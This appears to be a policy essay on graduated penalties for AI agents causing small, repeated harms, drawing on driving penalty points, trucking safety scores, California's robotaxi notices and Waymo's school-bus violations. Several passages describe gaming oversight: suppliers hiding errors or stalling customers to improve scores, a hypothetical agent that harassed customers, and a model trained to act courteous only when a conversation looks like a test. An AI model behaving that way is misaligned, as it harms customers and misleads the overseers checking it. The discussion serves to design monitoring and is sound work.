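Small harms might also contribute to a catastrophe without predicting one, as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Most writing on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, concerns what she calls decisive risk, such as a superintelligent system seizing control in a single event. She adds accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's institutions until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and economic disruption leave countries fragile, and cyberattacks on power grids then bring them down.

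The argument depends on how fast societies repair damage. Suppose AI systems do 100 units of damage to public trust each month, and people and institutions repair 20% of the existing damage each month. The total levels off at 500 units, where monthly repairs equal new damage. If the repair rate drops to 10%, it levels off at 1,000. The total grows without limit only if the harms keep increasing or the repair rate keeps falling. Kasirzadeh's scenario is therefore most plausible where AI damages the institutions that repair public trust, such as courts, the press and elections.

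One objection to Kasirzadeh's theory is that the harms it describes aren't small. Mass surveillance and manipulated elections are serious harms that governments already have reason to fight, whether or not they combine to cause a collapse. A second objection is that the theory doesn't specify how much damage is too much, so it is unclear what evidence would count against it. Critics can also point out that societies have absorbed spam, online fraud and constant data breaches, largely by building defences against them. Kasirzadeh can reply that past recoveries don't guarantee future ones when the harms arrive faster and affect several institutions at once. This is fair, but it supports monitoring for accumulative risk more than predicting it.

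Preventing small harms also would not necessarily prevent large ones. A company could have an excellent record on minor incidents and still fail to notice a different and much larger danger, as happened at Texas City.

The refund agent is a weak example of accumulative risk. The worst lasting effect of its errors is probably that some customers stop trusting online shops. The incidents at RubyGems and the German wiki are closer to what Kasirzadeh means, because both sites depend on letting strangers contribute. RubyGems reopened to new users after four days. If agents kept returning until sites like these closed to newcomers permanently, that loss would remain even after the damage from each incident had been repaired.

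## Graduated responses to a pattern of minor violations

It would be absurd to ban the refund agent over a single wrong refusal, or to do nothing after 4,000 of them. Road-safety regulators have a similar problem with drivers, since speeding is a good reason to take away someone's licence only when it happens repeatedly. They usually solve it with a graduated response, in which measures get stronger as violations accumulate.

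Each violation adds points according to its seriousness. The points shrink or expire with age, because a violation from three years ago is weak evidence of how somebody drives today. When the remaining points reach a set total, a stronger measure follows.

Letting points fade also means that the system tolerates some rate of misconduct indefinitely. Suppose an agent earns 2 points every month and keeps half of its total from one month to the next. Its total will rise from 2 to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, but never reach 4. If suspension starts at 4 points, the agent can continue at this rate forever. A regulator that chooses a threshold and a rate of fading therefore also sets, perhaps unintentionally, a permitted rate of violations.

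### Penalty points for drivers

In Spain, which introduced its system in July 2006, drivers lose points instead of collecting them. Most start with 12, and new drivers start with 8. They lose 4 points for running a red light and 6 for holding a phone while driving. A driver who goes two years without another offence returns to 12, and she can recover up to 6 sooner by taking a 12-hour course. At zero she loses her licence, and she normally has to wait six months, take a 24-hour course and pass a theory test to get it back. A driver with 12 points therefore loses her licence if the police catch her running three red lights in one year, but not if they catch her running one every three years.

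Spain's penalty points system seems to have saved lives at first. Castillo-Manzano, Castro-Nuño and Pedregal-Tercero (2010) estimated in *An econometric analysis of the effects of the penalty points system* that deaths in highway accidents fell by almost 12.6%, after accounting for the state of the economy. They expected this effect to last at least two years, but the effect on injuries had disappeared after one year.

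Other countries had similar results. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño (2012), in *Driving licenses based on points systems*, combined studies from around the world and found that accidents, deaths and injuries initially fell by 15 to 20%. The improvement wore off in under eighteen months, which they link to a lack of enforcement. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV similarly attributes it to drivers' small chance of being caught. A new points system frightens drivers, but they presumably stop worrying if they keep speeding and aren't penalised.

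Later research is somewhat more encouraging. Abay (2018), in *How effective are non-monetary instruments for safe driving?*, followed individual Danish drivers and found that they committed fewer offences after receiving a penalty point. *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety*, a review of 26 studies published up to September 2023, concludes that points licences improve road safety through deterrence. Neither result contradicts the 2012 finding, because points can change the behaviour of a driver who has just received some even if the effect on everybody else fades.

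Missed violations should be less of a problem with AI agents. The police see a tiny fraction of speeding drivers, but anyone who checks an agent's log properly can find most of its errors.

### Safety scores for trucking firms

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) scores companies rather than drivers. This makes its system a closer model for AI agents, because one company is responsible for what many trucks do. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) describes seven categories, including unsafe driving, drivers' working hours and vehicle maintenance. Each violation that inspectors record at the roadside has a severity weight from 1 to 10, based on how strongly that kind of violation is associated with crashes. FMCSA multiplies the weight by 3 for the first six months, by 2 for the next six months and by 1 for the second year, after which the violation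 no longer counts.

An invented firm with 12 trucks might have this record for unsafe driving, with one violation from each of three inspections:

| Violation | Severity | Age now | Score now | Score in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 4 | 2 months | 12 | 8 |
| Reckless driving | 10 | 9 months | 20 | 10 |
| Improper lane change | 4 | 17 months | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | | 36 | 18 |

FMCSA divides the total by the number of trucks, with an adjustment for trucks that cover unusually long distances, so this firm's result is 3. It then ranks the firm against others that had a similar number of inspections with unsafe-driving violations. An ordinary firm gets an alert if it is at or above the 65th percentile (the 100th is the worst). The threshold is stricter for firms that carry hazardous materials (the 60th percentile) and for passenger companies (the 50th), because their crashes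 often do more harm. If the invented firm commits no more violations, it will have only two such inspections on its record eight months from now. FMCSA requires three for a ranking, so the firm will no longer be ranked.

FMCSA uses the scores to decide where to send warning letters, inspectors and investigators. An alert is not itself a penalty, and an investigation may find nothing wrong. Firms can also contest their records. They can have a violation removed if a court dismisses the driver's ticket, and crashes that FMCSA judges the driver couldn't have prevented don't count towards the score.

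The scores identify riskier firms. In a 2014 FMCSA test, firms with at least one alert went on to have a 79% higher crash rate than active firms with none. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since one of the seven categories is a firm's past crashes. The test supports using a record of minor violations to decide which firms to investigate, especially because the violations and later crashes plausibly share causes such as tired drivers and worn brakes. It doesn't show that a warning letter makes a firm safer.

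Ranking firms against each other doesn't show whether the whole industry has improved or worsened. If every trucking firm halved its violations, roughly the same number of firms would still be above the threshold. With AI agents, a ranking is more likely to miss a fault that most of them share. If most refund agents run on the same model and wrongly refuse 0.4% of requests, none of them will stand out. A regulator would do better to measure agents against a fixed baseline, such as the error rate of human staff.

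Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the system. Their 2017 report, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement*, found the general approach reasonable but criticised the data quality and the way FMCSA had chosen its weights, which depended partly on expert judgement. It recommended trying item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each pupil's ability at the same time. For trucking, the method would estimate how safe each firm is and how much each kind of violation reveals about its safety, so nobody would have to choose the weights.

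FCCR's *FMCSA Drops IRT in Proposed Changes in Identifying Unsafe Motor Carriers* reports that FMCSA rejected the recommendation and simplified its own method instead. In November 2024, FMCSA confirmed that it would group similar violations and emphasize recent ones more, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking (2024). The insurance broker Cottingham & Butler explains that violations serious enough to take a driver or vehicle off the road will have a weight of 2, and all others a weight of 1. But the methodology FMCSA published in June 2026 still uses the 1-to-10 scale.

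There is a good case for simple weights in a graduated system, even if a statistician could devise more accurate ones. A firm that can calculate its own score knows what it has to improve and can show when the regulator has made a mistake.

### California's notices for driverless cars

California police used to have no way to ticket a driverless car, because state law required them to issue traffic citations to a licensed person. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) describes a Waymo robotaxi that made an illegal U-turn in front of officers in San Bruno. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees such a violation can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer.

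The manufacturer must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the car seemed to put people at risk of injury. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) states that the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that misses the deadline.

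The DMV then investigates and decides what the manufacturer must correct. If the manufacturer can't correct the problem or violations recur, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit, a spokesman says in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV can also impose narrower limits, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists restrictions on fleet size, operating area, speed and weather conditions.

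A notice carries no automatic fine. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that a fine of a few hundred dollars would matter much to a large technology company. In Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026), he argues that the documented record is more useful because it lets the DMV act on patterns.

San Francisco counted 8,309 parking tickets issued to Waymo between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The company paid $957,008 for them, or about $115 each. It got about 11 tickets a day in 2025 and 21 a day in 2026. Its fleet was growing, so each car may not have been parking illegally more often, but the fines didn't make illegal parking rare.

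These tickets are separate from the new notices, and the DMV does not seem to have published a count of the notices. California also has no table of weights for violations, no expiry date for a notice and no total that leads to a particular penalty. The DMV can therefore treat a rolling stop and a near miss with a road worker differently, but neither manufacturers nor the public can tell how close a manufacturer is to losing its permit.

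The DMV has already restricted Waymo over a pattern of incidents, though it has not said that police notices played a part. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway rides because its cars had been driving into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 of them. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three entered a construction zone on Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November.

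Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zones on Route 101, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV nevertheless found an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones where people were working. It noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective measures, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo can keep driving on ordinary streets, and can return to freeways once it shows that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

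This is a sensible graduated response because the DMV restricted the activity in which the errors occurred, without waiting for a death, and said what evidence it would need to lift the restriction. The return in July is less reassuring, because the same problem recurred four months later.

### A scheme for the refund agent

The DMV can restrict Waymo because Waymo needs a permit. Nobody needs a permit to run a refund agent, so a regulator would need new powers to impose the measures, or the supplier would have to accept them by contract. Payment-card networks already do something like this to shops. A shop with too many disputed payments can face extra charges and eventually lose the ability to take cards.

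Suppose a consumer regulator has these powers, and an independent monitor collects error totals from the 2,000 businesses. Each month the agent gets one point for every wrong refusal per 1,000 requests above the human rate, and half of its total carries over to the next month. If staff wrongly refuse 2 requests per 1,000 and the agent wrongly refuses 4, it gets 2 new points a month. An error in a $600 warranty claim could count a hundred times as much as one in a $6 refund.

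| Measure | When it starts | Who decides | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 point | The monitor | Pooled records that rule out chance |
| Narrower permissions | 3 points | The regulator | Errors after the warning, and the kinds of request where they occur |
| Human approval of every refusal | 3.5 points | The regulator | Errors that the narrower permissions haven't stopped |
| Suspension | 6 points, or concealment | The regulator, after hearing the supplier | An audit of the logs, and a replacement that will do better |
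| Withdrawal | Second suspension within two years | A tribunal, at the regulator's request | Failed repairs, tested on new records |

The agent has 2 points after a month, so the monitor warns the supplier, which must find the cause and propose a repair. If someone loaded last year's returns policy, replacing it will probably resolve the problem. A warning has minor consequences, so the monitor can send one on statistical evidence alone. Even the stricter test, with a false-alarm risk of 0.01%, needs far less than a month of pooled records.

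If nothing changes, the agent reaches 3 points after the second month. The regulator can then bar the agent from warranty claims and from the requests it handles worst, such as disputed ones. Because the supplier loses business under this restriction, it should be able to challenge the figures beforehand, as trucking firms can.

At 3.5 points, after the third month, a person has to approve every refusal, while the agent can still grant refunds by itself. If the agent refuses 50,000 requests a month and a clerk needs five minutes to check each one, the checks take about 4,170 hours and, at $20 an hour, cost about $83,000 a month. That is far more than the $12,000 that customers lose to the agent's excess errors, so the regulator should try cheaper measures first. But the expense also gives the supplier a strong reason to repair the agent for $50,000, since 2,000 businesses will question paying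 clerks to check its work.

The monitor has to keep tracking what the agent would have decided, not only the errors that reach customers. Otherwise, human approval would make the agent's record look excellent, the regulator would lift the restriction, and the wrong refusals would start again.

An agent that keeps wrongly refusing 0.4% of requests will never reach the 6 points needed for suspension, because its total will always stay below 4. To reach 6, it would have to wrongly refuse more than 0.5% of requests for months. This is deliberate, because once a person checks every refusal, few wrong ones reach a customer, and suspending the agent would achieve little. Suspension makes sense if the agent gets worse, if its errors overwhelm the people checking them, or if the supplier conceals its records.

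A suspended agent should have to pass a test on new requests before it returns, with staff making the real decisions during the test. Wald's test can limit to 1% the risk of readmitting an agent that still has a 0.4% error rate. If the repair has brought the error rate down to 0.2%, the test needs about 7,300 requests on average, which the 2,000 businesses receive in just over five hours. If errors come in batches of five, the test takes about a day, which is still short enough that there is no good reason to skip it. After a second suspension within two years, the regulator can ask a tribunal to withdraw the agent permanently, and the order should also cover the same agent under a new name.

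Compensation shouldn't wait for any of these thresholds, because the businesses owe customers their money whether or not a threshold is reached. Each business could pay 2.4 cents per request into a common fund. A business with 500 requests a month would pay $12, the average amount it wrongly keeps in that time. The United States has financed compensation for vaccine injuries in a similar way since 1988, through a small tax on each dose.

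The fund would return the $6 to a customer's card without waiting for her to claim it. The monitor therefore has to know which of the 50,000 refused customers were entitled to a refund, and a statistical estimate that there are 4,000 of them isn't enough. A second AI system, ideally one that runs on a different model, could sort the refusals, with people checking the doubtful cases. If checking costs more per customer than the $6 refund, it would be better to pay everyone whose case is doubtful.

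### Hidden errors and large fleets

One objection is that a supplier that could lose its licence has a reason to hide its errors. Even honest suppliers could suffer, because those that look hard for errors will find more than those that don't. Driverless cars show that outsiders alone can't catch all the errors that suppliers hide or miss. A paper from the California State Assembly quotes an estimate that the public reports only a fraction of the times robotaxis stop and block traffic, partly because few people are around to notice late at night.

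The monitor can answer much of this objection by auditing the logs itself. If the supplier reports only 2,000 of the 4,000 wrong refusals and labels the rest as correct, about 4% of its 48,000 supposedly correct refusals are wrong. An auditor who rechecks 200 of them at random can expect to find about eight errors, and has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding none. Concealment should also carry a much heavier penalty than the errors themselves, to give the supplier a reason to report them. Under the scheme, a supplier that reports all 4,000 errors gets a warning, while one that hides 2,000 of them can be suspended immediately.

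This reply depends on the logs being complete. A supplier that deletes refused requests would pass the audit. The monitor could compare the number of requests in the supplier's log with the number the businesses received, or occasionally buy and return something itself.

Another objection is that a large fleet will collect more points than a small one even if it behaves better. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo recorded 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, when it had more cars there. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that by 19 November 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 536 of the year's 572 reported autonomous-vehicle crashes in California. But Waymo has by far the most robotaxis, and its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV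 bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Many of the Los Angeles crashes also happened while the Waymo was stopped, which suggests that the other driver was often to blame.

Dividing the number of violations by miles or requests solves most of this problem. Drivers' licences lack this adjustment, so a Spaniard who drives all week has the same 12 points as one who drives only on Sundays. The refund scheme counts errors per 1,000 requests, so an agent used by 2,000 businesses faces the same standard as one used by 20. But for an agent with 20 businesses and 10,000 requests a month, the monitor will need about a month of records to distinguish an error rate of 0.4% from one of 0.2% under the stricter test, so small suppliers will get their warnings later.

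Total harm still matters for deciding whom to investigate first, because a small excess at a huge supplier can hurt more people than a large excess at a tiny one. A regulator can base penalties on the rate, because a supplier could escape penalties based on the total by splitting into ten companies, much as some trucking firms shed a bad record by registering again under a new name.

### Worse replacements and agents that feel no threat

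Suspending an agent can leave people worse off if its replacement does more harm. Robotaxi companies claim their cars injure fewer people than human drivers, although experts told the Los Angeles Times that the data still come from limited operating conditions. If the companies are right, some passengers who can no longer take a robotaxi on the freeway will be less safe with a human driver.

The best response is to restrict only the tasks the agent does badly. If an agent handles simple refunds better than staff but disputed ones worse, staff should handle the disputed ones. California's freeway ban follows the same logic. The regulator should also find out who will do the agent's work during a suspension. Replacing the refund agent overnight would take about 1,000 trained clerks. Without them, a million customers would wait for an answer, and the delay could easily harm them more than the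 agent's errors would. A staged suspension, in which businesses switch as they find staff, would avoid most of that harm.

But the prospect of a worse replacement shouldn't protect an agent indefinitely. Otherwise, a supplier could avoid suspension by becoming too large to replace. Requiring businesses to keep a backup, such as a second supplier or a few trained clerks, would make the threat of suspension believable.

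The last objection is that points deter only someone who can respond to them. A driver with 2 points left slows down because she wants to keep her licence. The refund agent isn't given its point total, and providing it might have no effect. The businesses that use the agent can't retrain its model.

Points can still work if they go to whoever can change the agent, which is why California sends its notices to manufacturers. The supplier could lose 2,000 customers, so it has a reason to find the fault or press the developer to find it. Several of the measures don't depend on deterrence. An agent that needs a person's approval to refuse a refund will do less harm even if nobody has changed the model or fears a penalty.

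A supplier may, however, respond to the points by improving its score without improving the agent. The easiest way to eliminate wrong refusals is to approve every refund request, even for worn shoes. The businesses would lose money on those approvals and would probably complain. It is harder to notice an agent that keeps asking a customer for more documents until she gives up. The agent hasn't refused her, so the monitor should count abandoned requests as refusals when it checks who was owed a refund.

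## The robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is out. Each pass was therefore a ticketable offence, but Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

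Strictly speaking, passing a stopped school bus is more than a small harm, because it meets the legal threshold for a ticket. But hardly anybody would sue over a single pass, and only a pattern of passes could have led to a recall of 3,000 vehicles. The case is also unusually well documented, because federal agencies have published filings and letters about the cause, the repair and the passes that came after it.

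### A feature for getting out of the way

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. If the software calculates that a car is in a priority vehicle's way, the car moves on. This is useful when, for example, a city bus is trying to pull away from a stop.

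The feature was old, and according to Waymo it hadn't caused this problem before. The software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025, and installed widely in mid-September, changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

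Testing each part separately might not have revealed this fault. The old feature worked as its designers intended, and the new prediction method may have been better overall. But the software could prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped, which apparently did no harm until the new predictions brought the two into conflict. Every car running the August software shared this tendency and could make the same mistake.

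### What the cameras on Austin's buses recorded

On 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected this, and the company later identified it as the first known event caused by the defect. Nobody issued a ticket. On the same day in Atlanta, somebody filmed a Waymo stopping for a school bus and then driving around the front of it, near children getting off. These may be the same event, but Waymo's filing doesn't name a city.

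The Atlanta video spread online, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with only that one incident on file. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and calls it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo. But School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide whether each case is an offence. They mail the citation to the car's registered owner,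 so every citation for a Waymo goes to the same company.

By 29 October the cameras had recorded 12 passes. The district's lawyer wrote to Waymo that day to ask for immediate action and $2,100 in unpaid fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

Without the cameras, Austin would have depended on a passer-by with a phone to record the incidents, as Atlanta did. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Los Angeles's school district said it had no documented incidents. That is reassuring only if someone there would have recorded a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus.

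### The repair in November and the passes after it

Waymo's engineers were also investigating, and in October they noticed that the cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular update, and Waymo installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus.

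In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, its lawyers counted 19 times that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five of these came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to say that it had updated its software. In one of those five, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and refused.

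Those five passes are weaker evidence against the repair than the district suggested. The last was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the new software, so some or all of the cars may not have had it yet. But Waymo's reassuring letter was premature, because the company sent it on the day the installation began.

Later passes are harder to excuse. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. Waymos passed more stopped buses on 11, 13 and 19 December, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports, and then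 on 12 and 14 January. Another did so on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It owned all the cars and had finished updating them three weeks earlier, so the recall only put that repair on record. News reports often mention the November update and the December recall as if they were separate repairs.

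### Why the counts differ

| Count | Who counted | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 citations | Waymo | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Citations that Waymo linked to the defect |
| 19 passes | Austin's schools | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | Every pass that the district considered illegal |
| 24 passes | Austin's schools | 19 August 2025 to 12 January 2026 | The same |
| 9 passes | Atlanta's schools | May 2025 to January 2026 | Every pass that the district recorded |

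Waymo's 12 citations include cases up to 14 November, so they are not the same 12 passes that Austin had recorded by 29 October. More importantly, Waymo counted only the cases it attributed to one defect, while Austin counted every pass.

Some of the Austin passes probably had other causes. The district's videos start in the first week of school, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, but Waymo didn't install the August software widely until mid-September. The defect involves cars that stop, or begin to stop, and then drive on, but some of the videos NewsNation describes show cars that didn't stop for the bus at all. Waymo explained the Atlanta case differently, saying that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the car couldn't see the lights or the stop sign.

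### Whether the repair worked

Austin had a little over five weeks of school between 17 November and 14 January, excluding about three weeks of holidays. The cameras recorded at least six passes in that time, compared with about eight expected at the old rate of 1.5 a week. Even if the update had changed nothing, the chance of recording six or fewer would have been about one in three, so these figures can't show that it helped.

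If the pass on 25 March was the only one in the following ten weeks, the cars had clearly improved, since the old rate would have produced about 13. But that improvement would have come after mid-January, which was two months after the repair that Waymo described in its recall.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 vehicles. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified took place after the repair.

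NHTSA can't have based its statement that most incidents came after the repair on Austin's public figures, which show 19 passes before 17 November 2025 and only seven with known dates afterwards. It must have used a different set of incidents, perhaps from other cities or from Waymo's own records. The filing keeps the total confidential but lists eight citations from Austin, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). These may be the citations from after the repair, but that is a guess.

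Most of the incidents came after the repair, but the period after it was also much longer. The defective software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while the following year had about 36 weeks of school. If NHTSA counted incidents over the whole year, a repair that prevented 70% of passes would still leave more of them in that year than in the nine weeks before it. A 70% reduction would be a real improvement, but not what Waymo led the district to expect in November.

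### The remote assistant who answered "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events from video. According to its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first, and three other cars then passed the bus.

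The Waymo sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance. After a fourth car had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it did the same.

This looks different from the defect in the recall. That defect made cars drive on to get out of the way, whereas this car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. Even if the November repair worked as Waymo intended, the car would still have passed the bus. The same harm may therefore have had at least two causes, only one of which Waymo had repaired.

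The assistant's mistake is also only part of the explanation. Even on a clear morning, the software needed help to tell whether the bus had its signals on. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it was still working on how its cars recognise those signals. Waymo also chose to let the car proceed on one person's answer, when it could have required a second opinion or made the car wait for as long as its sensors detected a stop arm.

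Almost six weeks earlier, in a letter of 3 December, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and how either the car or the remote assistant decides whether to pass a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

The cause of a pass doesn't matter to the school district, but an engineer has to know it, because retraining the driving software won't stop an assistant from misreading a picture. A regulator therefore needs to check both that the company has repaired the defect it reported and that the harm has stopped. If NHTSA had checked only whether Waymo had installed its update, it could have closed the case in November 2025.

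### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo has argued throughout that human drivers are worse. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and that he was confident their performance was "superior to human drivers". Waymo also says its cars have a twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do, but that could be true even if its cars were worse than human drivers around school buses.

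Human drivers also pass a lot of stopped school buses. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations by mid-January, and 24 of them, or about one in 290, went to Waymo. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver there if they made up more than that share of the vehicles that came upon a stopped bus, and worse if they made up less. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests that they were perhaps ten times worse, which he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate. He would be right if only about one in 2,900 of those vehicles was a Waymo.

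Peña's "thousands of encounters" can't settle this, because they cover the whole country, while the 24 passes happened in one city. In its December letter, NHTSA required Waymo to supply the missing figure, the number of times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, but the recall filing doesn't give that rate.

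A fair comparison also needs to include how often human drivers pass stopped school buses on the same streets. If someone has kept enough bus camera footage, an auditor could take a random sample of bus stops and count how many Waymos and how many other cars stopped or drove past. On East Oltorf Street, for example, the auditor would count five other cars that passed the bus and one Waymo that stopped and then passed it.

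Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98% of the drivers who received a citation in the first semester didn't receive a second, while Waymo kept getting them. Koopman adds that a person with dozens of such offences would probably have lost their licence.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo. In a city with hundreds of thousands of drivers, 7,000 citations is only one or two per hundred drivers, so few people would get a second one even if they learned nothing from the first. Waymo's fleet also drives as far as several thousand people combined. But Waymo knew about the problem by October, and its cars were still passing stopped school buses in March. A person who did that after five months of warnings would get little credit for the distance they had driven in the meantime.

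According to Koopman, Texas imposed no visible penalty beyond the tickets, and he would like the state to have a points system for robotaxis. In his account, Texas has nothing like California's notices of noncompliance. The school district could ask Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, but it didn't make the company do so. Koopman also mentions milder measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to keep away from stopped buses. As far as he knew, Waymo had chosen neither.

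### What remains undecided

In its latest reply, Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin had about 20 weeks of school between the pass on 25 March and that statement in November. At the old rate, the cameras would have recorded about 30 passes. If there were really none, and Waymo still drove as much during bus hours, the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

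However, this claim is Waymo's own, and a robotaxi can pass a stopped school bus without being cited. The first known event in Waymo's recall filing brought no citation, and many places depend on witnesses to report violations. Waymo's statement also doesn't identify the improvements, so outsiders can't tell whether they concern the driving software, the remote assistants or the cars' routes.

EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it will answer NHTSA's questions and would welcome more discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. This request is reasonable, because by November 2026 the cars had presumably received many updates since the one NHTSA is now examining. If the agency concludes that the old repair was inadequate, it will also have to find out whether a later version has solved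 the problem.

NHTSA hasn't concluded that yet. Its query is supposed to establish whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and it could lead to a new or wider recall. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause of the January pass either. Its preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No", and it gives no such detail about any of the other passes after the repair. The board can only make recommendations. It opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, so its findings may not appear before early 2027.

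## Whether retraining removes the disposition

After a regulator suspends an agent for a pattern of small harms, the developer will usually retrain the model and report that the harm has stopped. Even an accurate report can be a poor reason to redeploy the agent.

The retention agent harassed customers who tried to cancel. Suppose its developer trains the model on 5,000 cancellation requests with courteous replies, tests it on 1,000 new ones and finds no harassment. The training may have removed the disposition to pressure people. It may have suppressed the disposition only in cancellation requests, in which case the agent would still harass customers who are late with a payment. Or it may have taught the model to be courteous when a conversation looks like a test.

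Testing more cancellation requests won't tell these possibilities apart, because all of them predict polite replies. The tester has to change something.

| What the tester changes | Disposition removed | Suppressed in cancellations | Courteous only in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No harassment | No harassment | No harassment |
| The situation, such as a late payment | No harassment | Harassment | No harassment |
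| The signs of a test, by using real conversations | No harassment | No harassment in cancellations | Harassment |
| The model, by training it further on unrelated work | No harassment | Harassment may return | Hard to predict |

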